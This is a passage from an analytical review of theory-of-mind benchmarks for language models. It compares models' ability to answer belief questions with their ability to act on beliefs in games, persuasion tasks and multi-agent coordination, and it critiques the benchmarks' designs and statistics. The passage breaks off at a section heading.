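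The explicit scores on these two benchmarks are also low, and a gap can't be larger than the explicit score. Each DynToM question has seven or eight options, so GPT-oss's scores of 16.6% and 11.7% are close to what guessing would achieve. Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a table of the correct mental states in each scene, but this didn't help much, and the best overall score was 42.2%. The models apparently struggled to reason about changes in mental states even when they didn't have to infer the states themselves.

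All three models are small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in much larger ones.

### Choosing what to do

*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) introduced Thinking for Doing (T4D), in which the model has to choose an action based on what the characters believe. In the Sally-Anne scene, for example, the question might be which person a helpful bystander should speak to. The answer is Sally, because only she is wrong about where the marble is. The question doesn't mention beliefs, so the model has to infer that they matter.

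*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that models struggle to make such inferences when planning what to do. But T4D is easy to score only because the model makes a single choice and the scenario ends there. The model can't discover that Sally already knew, or that she didn't understand the message. A model could also do well by always picking the person who left the room, which works in most Sally-Anne stories.

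### Repeated games against simple partners

Riemer and colleagues had language models play Rock, Paper, Scissors for 100 rounds against a partner that always played Rock. The models soon predicted correctly that the partner would play Rock again, but they kept choosing all three moves about equally often.

To measure the two abilities separately, Riemer and colleagues score literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the partner's next move. They score functional theory of mind by regret, which is the difference between the best total reward available against that partner and the reward the model received:

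regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t), summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

where r*_t is the reward of the best strategy in round t and r_t is the model's own. If a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, always playing Paper against Rock earns 1 point per round. Playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. The table gives results against partners that repeat a single move. The simple learning program records which moves have worked well and uses no language model.

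| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Prediction and play have to be scored separately, because neither score reliably indicates the other. Llama 2 70B predicted almost as well as the learning program but played no better than a random player. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a model trained to reason at length before answering, played as well as the learning program even though less than two-thirds of its predictions were right.

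Putting the model's prediction of its partner's move in the prompt did not ensure that the model acted on it. Mixtral's predictions were still 92% correct with this prompt, and acting on them would have given a regret of 0.12 per round, but its actual regret was 0.64. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced its prediction accuracy to 33.5%, about the level of guessing, and didn't improve its play over the simplest prompt.

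Riemer and colleagues extended the tests to two more games, so that a general tendency to be nice or competitive couldn't explain the results. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by making the same choice, but they prefer different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Large gaps between prediction and play appeared in these games too.

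They also used partners with a tit-for-tat style, which respond to the model's earlier moves. This matters for a test of active interaction because the model's moves now affect how its partner behaves, whereas a partner that always plays Rock does the same thing whatever the model does. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled was less reliable with these partners. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.91 per round, compared with 0.22 for the learning program, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it was 4.79, compared with 0.25. But it beat the learning program in the Battle of the Sexes.

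The models that mixed their moves evenly were playing the equilibrium strategy for Rock, Paper, Scissors, which is defensible because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy protects against the worst possible opponent but does badly against the actual one. Language models mostly deal with people and programs that don't play perfectly, so the ability to adapt is more useful to them. This seems right for a partner that has played Rock 50 times in a row.

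A more serious problem is that an agent can do well in these games without attributing mental states to anyone. The learning program gets low regret by recording rewards, and a partner that always plays Rock has no beliefs worth modelling. Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent can adapt without an explicit model of another mind, and argue that the ability matters more than the mechanism. That is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy a system, but low regret in these games is very weak evidence that the system reasons about beliefs.

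Riemer and colleagues also propose a useful way to check whether a game rewards adaptation, which is to take the best strategy against one randomly chosen partner, play it against another, and measure the regret. In Rock, Paper, Scissors with partners who each repeat a single move, Paper beats Rock, ties with Paper and loses to Scissors. It averages 0, while the best response to each partner would score 1, so the expected regret is 1 per round. If the regret were close to zero, one fixed strategy would do well against every partner and the game would be a poor test.

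They call existing benchmarks "broken" because most measure only literal theory of mind. Their results show only that good predictions didn't guarantee good play in several open models from 2023 and 2024. A question benchmark can still properly test whether a model can answer its questions, and that may be enough for some uses, such as advising a person who will make the decision.

### Persuading by choosing what to reveal

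The partners in the persuasion game MindGames have something closer to a mental state, because they know some facts but not others and have preferences. The tested system must change the partner's choice by deciding which facts to reveal.

Moore and colleagues give the persuader and the target three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Learning two of those four would make the target choose the persuader's preferred proposal, but learning all four would make it choose a different one. For example, suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target currently favours C. If the target likes both speed and safety, it will switch to A on learning that A increases speed and C reduces safety. If it also learns that B increases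 both speed and trust, it will choose B.

The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences and the information it has. It answers questions truthfully but offers no information unasked, and it accepts everything the persuader tells it. The persuader can't lie. Only the right facts will change the target's choice, so the persuader can't win by charm or by a stock of good arguments.

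In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, and a single message can be enough to win. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask the target for this information. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78% of the revealed games, compared with 22% for people. In the hidden games, people won 29% and did significantly better than o1-preview, which didn't significantly beat 10%, Moore and colleagues' generous estimate of chance.

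The messages show why, since people asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while the models did so in at most 23%. On its first turn, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people, and a persuader that reveals too much can't take those facts back. People won more often the more messages they sent, but the models won about equally often whether they sent one message or eight.

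People's scores are low as well, and seeing the target's mental state didn't help them. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions, and a player may have to track up to seventeen pieces of information. Some people never persuaded the target and others always did. The average of 29% is therefore a poor measure of how well people persuade one another.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, which won 65% of the revealed games and 6% of the hidden ones. They then replaced the program with people who played the same role, with assigned preferences and a bonus for choosing well. Against these targets, o3 won 51% of the hidden games and human persuaders won 34%. A third experiment used people's own opinions. o3 again did better than human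 persuaders, significantly so when it could see information about the target's views.

So o3 was better than people at persuading human targets, even though it almost never persuaded the program. Human targets may volunteer what they want without being asked, and they may respond to rhetoric that the program ignores. Either would let o3 win without first working out what the target knew. The sample is small, because Moore and colleagues had to exclude 182 of the 413 games because the target's initial choice didn't fit the assigned preferences, leaving only 43 hidden games with o3. But the result is a good reason not to treat success at persuasion as evidence of theory of mind, since the version with the most realistic targets also has the most ways to win.

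### Creating beliefs by moving people and objects

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models change beliefs without conversation. They reversed the format of ExploreToM, Sclar and colleagues' story generator, in which a model reads a story and says what each character believes. In the reversed format, the model receives a list of beliefs and has to make the characters hold them.

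For example, the goal may be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is in the reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception. She doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. Other goals are second-order, such as making one person believe that another believes something. Harder tasks combine up to three goals.

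This design's great advantage is that every task has a matching set of questions. For each task, Slater and colleagues generated a story in which the same goals are achieved, then asked the model about each resulting belief and fact. A model passes only if it answers every question correctly. The table is calculated from their counts for the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs.

| Model | Answered all questions | Created the beliefs | Created them, where it had passed the questions | Created them, where it had failed the questions |
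|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

Among these four models, the ranking by action is the reverse of the ranking by answers. The differences in answers are small, and the two Claude models are only one task apart, so the results don't show that answering well makes a model act badly. But choosing the model with the best answers would have meant choosing the one that was worst at acting. This is better evidence for Riemer and colleagues' argument than their own games provide, because it comes from frontier models and the tasks actually depend on beliefs.

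GPT-5 is an exception to the idea that acting is harder than answering. It created the required beliefs in 73% of the tasks whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form. The task design could also contribute, because an agent can choose a simple route to the goal, while the questions are about a story someone else has arranged. The sequence that worked for Olivia (show, send away, change) would also produce many other false beliefs, so a model could apply it by rote.

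The 40 human participants created the false beliefs in 55% of tasks, considerably less often than GPT-5 did. They used a drag-and-drop display instead of text and had first passed two practice tasks. Their performance varied less than GPT-5's across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may do better.

Both people and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues find this encouraging, since a model that is worse at misleading people is safer, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The task is also easier than real deception because the characters go wherever the model sends them without wondering why.

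### Planning, and noticing that beliefs matter

When a system fails to act on someone's belief in an active test, it may not have worked out the belief, it may have worked it out but planned badly, or it may not have realised that anyone's belief was relevant. A low score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the failures in Riemer and colleagues' games clearly don't come from misunderstanding the partner. In one condition, they told Llama 3 70B what the partner was about to play, so it had nothing to infer. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.24 per round, about three times that of the learning program, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it was 0.84, almost ten times as high. Removing either the record of past rounds or the table of rewards from the prompt reduced the Prisoner's Dilemma figure to between 0.2 and 0.25. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the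 model has trouble reasoning over a long prompt. That is a weakness in an agent, but it would also affect tasks that involve no other minds.

The planning explanation fits MindGames less well, at least in its simple form. When o1-preview could see what the target knew and wanted, it chose the right facts to reveal in most games, but it had difficulty finding out this information when it was hidden. Moore and colleagues then tried a variant of the hidden game in which the model had to choose explicitly, on every turn, between asking and revealing. It won 80% of these games, about the same as in the revealed version. With only 20 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which is still far above chance. So the model could ask useful questions and use the answers, but it mostly failed to do so when the format didn't present asking as an option.

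GPT-4o and two Llama models without extended reasoning asked more questions in every variant but didn't win more often, so a lack of questions can't fully explain their failures. In their 2026 follow-up, Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3's failures could come from limits in planning or memory, or from the program's unusually terse replies. A control that gave the system the target's mental state but required just as many steps would help separate these possibilities.

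Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that researchers have neglected the decision of whether to use theory of mind. In their account, a system first decides whether it needs to reason about other minds and how many levels deep to go, then draws the right inference at that depth. The second step is to estimate P(Y | do(DoM(k)), X), where X is the situation, Y is the thing to be inferred, k is the depth, DoM stands for depth of mentalising, and "do" means that the depth has already been set.

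Most benchmarks indicate the order of belief in the wording of the question. For example, "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" makes it clear that the answer depends on Anne's view of Sally. Wagner and colleagues asked models to state the order of belief required by questions in Hi-ToM and FANToM. GPT-3.5 did poorly, GPT-4o-mini did well and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. Models at the time still found these benchmarks hard, so the difficulty must lie mainly in inferring the answer. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o can recognize when it needs to consider other minds, because a model can find the order by counting verbs such as "thinks" in the question.

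SimpleToM's results make more sense in these terms. Only the awareness question directs the model to Mary's mind. The reminder adds that direction to the behaviour question, and Llama's score more than doubled when it was present. But Llama still got 37% of the behaviour questions wrong with its own statement about Mary's awareness in the prompt. Failing to think of her awareness can't explain those errors, so Llama must also have some difficulty applying a mental state it already knows.

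Reasoning about minds can also be a mistake. Wagner and colleagues point out that it takes time and effort, and that people working together can often rely on shared habits instead. Thinking too many levels deep can make someone suspect a cooperative partner of hostile motives, while thinking too few levels deep can leave them open to deception.

Wagner and colleagues therefore want interactive tests that vary how cooperative the situation is and how deeply the partners reason. These tests should also include cases where other people's beliefs make no difference to the best action. For example, if Mary's crisps were in a clear jar and she had already noticed the mould, a system that understood her would have no reason to warn her.

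## Benchmarks in which both sides model each other

Most of the partners in the tests above respond to the model's actions without inferring its reasons. The programmed target in MindGames, for example, accepts every fact it is given and infers nothing from what is left out. A more suspicious target, told only about proposals A and C, might wonder why nobody had mentioned B. The persuader would then have to consider what its choice of facts reveals about its own aims, as well as how each fact affects the target's decision.

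In a symmetric benchmark, the model must also work out how its partner will interpret what it says and does, as in the version of the Sally-Anne scene where Sally interprets the robot's silence. The partner must do the same for the model, and a misunderstanding by one can mislead both.

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) sets four conditions for a symmetric test. All agents have the same possible actions, so none is only a speaker or only a listener. No agent has complete information. Each agent can observe the others at least in part, since it would otherwise have no basis for guessing what they know. Finally, an agent that reasons only about its own knowledge, without modeling the others, can't do as well as the best possible agent.

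The condition about actions is stricter than mutual modelling requires, since a prison guard and a prisoner can do very different things and still think hard about each other. MindCraft, which Ma and colleagues mark as symmetric, often fails this condition because its players usually have different tools. The four conditions also describe only the task, so a game can meet all of them even if every other agent in it follows a fixed routine.

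### Keeping track of who has heard what

Sclar and colleagues built SymmToM to meet these conditions. It is a square grid in which three or four agents collect pieces of information, represented by arbitrary symbols. On each turn, an agent moves one cell or stays put, and calls out one piece. Each agent can see the whole grid but hears only agents in neighbouring cells, so it often sees two others meet without hearing what they say.

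An agent earns a point for each new piece it hears, and a point for each agent that learns something new from it. Once it has every piece, it can step onto its own "recharge base" for a larger reward, equal to the number of other agents times the number of pieces. It then forgets everything it learned from the others and starts collecting again. The other agents need to notice this, because an agent that knew a piece a moment ago may need to hear it again.

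Agents can also infer from rewards what other agents know. If a red agent calls out a piece next to a green agent and earns nothing, the green agent must already have known the piece, perhaps from a blue agent it met earlier.

Sclar and colleagues trained agents by trial and error for 60,000 episodes in each of 12 versions of the game. Some agents had no memory and some had a general-purpose memory. Others kept a table of which agent knew which piece of information, and used one of three methods to handle meetings they couldn't hear. The table below gives the rewards for three agents on a six-by-six grid with six pieces of information.

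| Agent | What it has to go on | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The last turn only | 18 |
| General memory | Whatever it learns to retain | 19 |
| Table, cautious | Exchanges it heard itself | 26 |
| Table, assumes good play | As above, plus a guess that the others said whatever earned most | 26 |
| Table, estimates | As above, but with learned probabilities | 20 |
| True states supplied | What every agent really knows | 48 |
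| Fixed routine | No model of the others | 53 |

Keeping a table of what others know raised the reward from 19 to 26, and replacing the agent's estimates with the true states raised it to 48. The agents learned in the same way and differed mainly in their information about one another, which is good evidence that this information helped. It helped less in easier versions. With only three pieces on the same grid, the agent without memory earned 40 and the one with the true states earned 42.

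The last row is harder to reconcile with the claim that the game requires theory of mind. In the fixed routine, every agent walks to the centre of the grid, calls out its pieces in turn until it has them all, and then visits its base, without considering what the others know. Sclar and colleagues included this routine to show where learning fails even with perfect information. It beat the agents with the true states in 9 of the 12 versions, scoring 99 to their 33 in the largest. The routine works because every agent follows it. A high reward in SymmToM therefore doesn't prove that an agent models the others, although a cleverer agent might still beat the routine by doing so.

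Sclar and colleagues also controlled some agents to set up particular situations, as a psychologist would. In the second-order test, the tested agent has to head for the place where another agent will go to share information. The agents passed about 75% of the time, including the one with no memory and no model of others (74%) and the one with the true states (76%), so the test doesn't measure second-order theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues suspect that the tested agent was only responding to the other agent's movement.

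### Predicting partners from recorded games

The other two symmetric entries in the 2023 table are MindCraft and Collaborative Plan Acquisition (CPA). Both use games played by people. For *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) recorded 100 games in which two people had to create a particular material in a modified version of Minecraft. Players make new materials by hitting blocks or by stacking two blocks together. Each player receives only part of the recipe and, in most games, only some of the tools. In one game, only player A knows how to make yellow wool, and only player B knows that it leads to the goal. The players can communicate only through the game's text chat.

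Every 75 seconds the game pauses and each player answers three questions: whether a player has made a certain material, whether a player knows how to make one, and what a player is making right now. The questions come in pairs. While B answers "Has the other player made Blue Wool until now?", A answers "Have you created Blue Wool?" Each player's answer about herself is the key for scoring her partner's answer. This is an advantage over story benchmarks, in which a writer decides what a character would think, because the key records what a player reported about her own mind during the game.

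The answers also show that people come to understand each other by interacting. At the start of a game, the two players' answers about what one of them was making matched about 12% of the time. By the end, they matched over 60% of the time.

Bara and colleagues tested a computer model by having it answer in place of one player, using that player's part of the recipe and the video and chat up to that point. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) later added labels for the purpose of each chat message, such as asking or instructing. The table gives the best F1 scores (maximum 100), which balance wrong predictions against missed cases.

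| What the model predicts about the partner | 2021 model | 2023 model with message labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she has made a material | 53.6 | 59.3 | 67.0 |
| Whether she knows how to make one | 49.1 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| What she is making now | 8.5 | 14.9 | 46.0 |

The 2023 model did nearly as well as people on the question about the partner's knowledge, but people did poorly on it too. The question in the last row, which has 21 possible answers, is the most revealing. People were far from perfect on it, but they did about three times as well as the model.

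A player who doesn't know what her partner is making can ask. In the recorded games, players who agreed about the current task had exchanged more messages beforehand than players who disagreed. The model has to rely on whatever the recorded player asked, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would play. Bara and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system with poorer perception would probably cause more repetitions and corrections than two people do, so training on human conversations may not prepare a model for its own conversations.

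CPA uses the same kind of recording, with 60 additional games, but its task is about what is missing from each player's plan. The model sees one player's plan, the chat and the video, and has to predict which steps of the complete plan that player did not receive and which steps her partner did not receive.

Models had an F1 of 17 to 21 for the player's own missing steps and 71 to 75 for the partner's. To find her own missing steps, the player has to consider every possible link between materials, which is 90 links for ten materials if direction matters. To find her partner's, she only has to decide which of the steps in front of her the partner doesn't have. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that models know other minds better than their own.

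The higher score may not reflect much insight either. Suppose the partner lacks 60% of the steps in the player's plan. A rule that marks every step as missing would be right 60% of the time and find every missing step, for an F1 of 75 (2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6). Bara and colleagues compare their full models with a simpler version that scores 71.3, but not with such a rule. They recommend that each partner tell the other what the other seems to lack and ask about what she lacks herself.

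### A team of language models

Language models play in the search-and-rescue game with coloured bombs, which surveys classify in conflicting ways. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) puts three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie in a building with five rooms and five bombs. To defuse a bomb, the team has to cut its coloured wires in the right order, and the agents start with different cutters. Each agent sees the contents of its own room and where its teammates are, but it learns what they have done or found only if they tell it. The team has 30 rounds to score up to 90 points.

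| Team | Score | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 38 | 30 |
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 with written notes | 90 | 12.3 |
| Agents trained on the game | 90 | 11 |
| Central planner with full information | 90 | 6 |

The notes more than halved the time GPT-4 needed. Li and colleagues call them "belief states", but the notes mostly record facts about the building, such as the order of colours on a bomb that an agent has inspected. Without them, the agents could remember only the previous two rounds, so most of the gain probably comes from better memory rather than better reasoning about teammates. Each result is also based on only three games.

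Li and colleagues tested theory of mind separately, by interrupting the game with questions. After an agent acted, they asked it whether a teammate knew about the result, for instance that Alpha had found bomb 3 in room 5. Other questions asked what the agent itself knew, or what a teammate believed about the agent's knowledge. Human judges with access to the full record decided the right answers. They considered whether the teammate was in the room, had been there before or had received a message about the result.

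This is a good way to connect belief questions with play, because the agent's own moves and messages create the situation it is asked about. But the judges found some of the higher-order questions ambiguous. Hearing a message doesn't guarantee that the listener understood or remembers it, especially when the listener forgets everything older than two rounds.

### Clues that someone else has to interpret

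In Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers proposed as an AI challenge in 2020, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except her own. Players can give one another a limited number of hints about the colour or number of a card. Because hints are scarce, a good player considers why her partner chose a particular hint. If he tells her that one of her cards is a 1, he probably means that she should play it now. He has to predict that she will read the hint that way.

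Decrypto is a word game in which a player gives clues that a teammate should understand but an eavesdropping opponent should not. The player has to predict how two people with different knowledge will read the same clue. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) adapted the game to test language models and included versions of two classic psychology experiments. The leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these experiments than older models, though they weren't necessarily worse at winning the game. More reasoning may therefore not always bring better theory of mind.

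In SOTOPIA, language agents play characters who talk to each other in social situations. This is closer to ordinary life than a card game, but agents can also succeed through tact or skilful bargaining. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, point out that SOTOPIA has no physical setting and that Hanabi hides card values rather than facts about a space. They also write that Hanabi has no communication constraints, which is wrong, since the game limits hints and this limit makes each hint worth interpreting.

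### Secrets and scarce messages in a simulated home

EnactToM, which Juneja and colleagues released in May 2026, puts teams of language-model agents in a simulated three-dimensional home. It has 300 tasks, mostly for two or three agents. All the agents receive a general description of the task, such as preparing the house for an inspection. Each agent also receives secrets, such as the exact cabinet where an object belongs or a room that the agent can't enter. The secrets contain facts but no advice about whom to tell. Every task limits the number of messages, and in 57% of tasks some agents can't contact each other directly.

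The agents share a goal in every task, and in half of the tasks each agent also has a private goal. Juneja and colleagues write that the private goals don't directly conflict with the shared one, but in one of their examples the team needs a fridge open at the end and one agent needs it closed.

The goals combine facts about the home with facts about knowledge. K_a(p) means that agent a knows p, either from seeing it or from a message. One example goal is:

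on(bowl, table) and K_0(K_1(on(bowl, table))) and open(cabinet)

The bowl has to be on the table, agent 0 has to know that agent 1 knows this, and the cabinet has to be open. The K operators are nested two deep, but Juneja and colleagues count this as first-order reasoning for agent 0 because the only other mind involved is agent 1's. The nesting in the benchmark goes up to three.

A planning program with access to everyone's secrets checks that a solution exists. In this example, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table and sees it there. It sends one message to tell agent 0 where the bowl is and another to tell agent 0 that it knows. One of the agents then opens the cabinet.

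A task that has a solution on paper could still be too hard for an agent that can't find the bowl. Juneja and colleagues therefore run each candidate task with all the secrets revealed to every agent, and reject it if the team still fails. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. The check is the benchmark's best feature because it removes many tasks that are hard for reasons unrelated to who knows what.

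The score for action, which Juneja and colleagues call functional, depends only on the physical part of the goal. In the example, the team succeeds if the bowl is on the table and the cabinet is open, even if agent 0 does not know what agent 1 knows. The K part becomes a question after the task ends, and the answers give the literal score. The designers try to arrange the secrets so that it is difficult for a team to succeed without the knowledge that the goal specifies.

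Each team attempts each task three times, and Juneja and colleagues report three figures:

- Avg is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- Pass@3 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeds.
- Pass^3 is the share of tasks on which all three succeed.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, Pass@3 would be 1 − (1 − p)³ and Pass^3 would be p³. A team that succeeds half the time would score 87.5% on Pass@3 but 12.5% on Pass^3. Juneja and colleagues emphasise Pass^3, the stricter measure, because they want coordination that a team can reproduce.

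### Reporting and acting on two sets of tasks

EnactToM has a standard split and a hard split. On the hard split, all seven models that Juneja and colleagues tested scored 0% on functional Pass^3, and their literal Pass^3 scores averaged 16.4%. Juneja and colleagues instead compare the functional 0% with the literal Avg score of 45.0%, which makes the gap look much larger. The table below uses Avg throughout.

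| Model | Standard: functional | Standard: literal | Hard: functional | Hard: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

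The last three models have missing attempts, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures, so their scores are too low by an unknown amount. The other four average 27.9% functional and 26.7% literal on the standard split, so there is no overall gap, though both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. On the hard split, the same four average 4.8% functional and 50.6% literal. The large gap appears only there, both because the models acted successfully less often and because they answered correctly almost twice as often.

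Juneja and colleagues don't explain why the answers improved. It may be because less happens when a team fails. If nobody opened or mentioned the cabinet, predicting that a teammate knows nothing about it will often be right. A baseline that always gave this answer would test the explanation.

Juneja and colleagues also describe 150 tasks in each split, but the percentages and error margins in the results table fit 40 tasks per split, 22 cooperative and 18 with private goals. Gemini-Pro's 12.5% on standard functional Pass^3 would be 5 tasks out of 40, and its margin of 4.5 points on Avg matches 120 attempts, or three per task, rather than the 450 that 150 tasks would give. With 40 tasks, a model that scores zero on Pass^3 could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

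The zeros add little information beyond the averages. Gemini-Pro's 6.7% corresponds to 8 successes in 120 attempts, and its Pass@3 of 20% means that each success was on a different task. A model that succeeds so rarely would almost never succeed three times in a row on the same task.

#### How far selection produces the gap

An automated coding agent writes the EnactToM tasks, using earlier tasks as examples. In the standard split, 80% of these examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 90% in the hard split. Juneja and colleagues also describe a filter that keeps a task only if a model fails it with partial information and passes it with full information.

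Selecting tasks on which models fail to act correctly can create a gap between acting and answering where none existed. Suppose a model acts correctly on 40 of 100 tasks and answers the belief questions correctly on 40, and the two results are unrelated. If only the 60 tasks on which it acted incorrectly are kept, the model will have answered correctly on about 24 of them, so it scores 40% on the questions and zero on action. Keeping only the tasks with wrong answers would produce the opposite gap.

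EnactToM's selection is less direct, because its hard tasks are new ones modelled on old failures. Models that had no part in choosing the examples also did worse on them. Gemini-Pro's functional score, for example, fell from 39.2% to 6.7%. The hard tasks therefore seem to be harder in general, not just for particular models. But the process selected only for failures of action, and nothing in it made the belief questions harder. Selection probably accounts for a large part of the gap between functional and belief scores on the hard split, and results on the standard split don't support a general gap of that size.

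The filter that compares partial with full information provides stronger evidence that the tasks depend on who knows what, but it lets in some tasks by chance. If a model passes a task half the time regardless of its information, it has a one-in-four chance of failing with partial information and passing with full information. Running each condition several times would let in fewer such tasks.

The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because a question about a teammate needs one correct judgement, while a team may need a good decision from every member. If each of three agents independently makes the right decision 40% of the time, all three do so in only 6.4% of attempts. The questions also come at the end, when an agent may have learned something it didn't know when it had to act. To show that models fail to use what they know, researchers would need to ask the questions at the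 moment of decision and count how often an agent that answered correctly still made the wrong move.

#### What goes wrong in the failed tasks

Juneja and colleagues read the records of 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knows what. In one task, only agent 0 knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43, and it can send just one message. It works on other things for 15 turns, while agent 1 guesses cabinet 40 and tells agent 2 to put the frame there, without mentioning that this is a guess. By the time agent 0 sends its message, agent 2 has put the frame in the wrong place and has no messages left.

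Agent 0 failed to foresee what the others would do without its information, which is a failure of theory of mind under almost any definition. The failure with the fridge is more closely tied to symmetry. The agent with the private goal tells everyone that it will close the fridge and then closes it, seemingly without considering that its teammates can read the announcement and open the fridge again.

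Some of the other cases are less convincing. In one, an agent opens a fridge and never tells the teammate who is supposed to know. This silence couldn't have made the team fail, because the scoring rules count only the physical state of the fridge. The team more likely failed because it was still looking for a bottle near the end.

Better evidence that deciding whom to tell is difficult comes from another comparison, in which Juneja and colleagues let the secrets include instructions, such as asking a particular teammate to open the fridge and passing on the result. The average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, so the agents could evidently carry out many of the plans they had failed to devise. Juneja and colleagues don't report how well people do, so some of the tasks may be very hard for anyone with so few messages.

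### Copies, other models and people

A system's score on a symmetric benchmark also depends on its partners, and the benchmarks use very different kinds of partners.

| Benchmark | Partners of the tested system |
|---|---|
| SymmToM | Agents that learned alongside it |
| MindCraft and CPA | None during the test; it observes people who played with people |
| Bomb defusal | Two more agents running the same language model |
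| EnactToM | Apparently other agents running the same model, since the results have one row per model |
| Decrypto | Language models, and people in some experiments |

Hanabi and SOTOPIA can work with any of these kinds of partner.

An agent paired with a copy of itself can predict its partner by working out what it would do itself with the partner's information. People also use this form of theory of mind, but it works best when the other mind is nearly the same as one's own. A model could do well with copies and still misjudge a person who is more cautious, forgets things or understands a word differently. Agents that learn together can also develop private codes. Sclar and colleagues warn that their agents might give special meanings to certain movements or messages, though they saw no sign of this.

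In other situations, copies of the same model do worse than strangers would. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, but small differences between them soon let them pass. Two copies that reason the same way may keep making the same move. *Theory of Scene* (2026) studies teams in which every agent runs the same model, differs from the others only in a publicly known role, and must act at the same moment as the others without communicating. In the subtitle's phrase "symmetry trap", symmetry means that the agents are alike, which is separate from whether they model each other.

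Swapping partners between teams can show how much of a score depends on the partners' familiarity with each other. Suppose two copies of model A succeed on 80% of tasks, as do two copies of model B, but a mixed pair succeeds on only 30%. Both models can do the tasks, so the drop must come from how they interpret each other, and testing only copies would have missed it. The human-AI games in Decrypto apply the same idea to people, the partners that matter most for many uses of AI.

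People are harder to use as partners because they adapt. A patient person can make up for a poor model by repeating herself, asking what it meant or doing its share of the work, so the team's score may reflect her theory of mind rather than the model's. Researchers can estimate her contribution by also pairing her with a simple program that doesn't model its partner and comparing the two scores.

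## Telling mental-state reasoning apart from other skills in interactive tests

When two agents have to succeed together, their score doesn't show how well each one did its part. Suppose one agent knows which of two boxes holds a prize and has to point it out to a partner. It points clearly in 90% of rounds, and the partner follows a clear signal 40% of the time and otherwise guesses. The pair finds the prize in 68% of rounds (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, plus half of the remaining 0.64). A pair with these two rates swapped, so a poor pointer and an excellent follower, would also score 68%.

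An agent can also win through luck or habit, or lose for reasons unrelated to other minds. It might correctly infer what its partner believes but turn the wrong way, or answer in a format that the test software can't read. Earlier benchmarks partly addressed this problem. Juneja and colleagues removed EnactToM tasks that teams failed even with full information, and Sclar and colleagues measured how much SymmToM agents gained from access to one another's true states. Between July and October 2026, three research groups published designs intended to separate reasoning about minds from other skills more directly.

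### Opponents whose beliefs can be calculated

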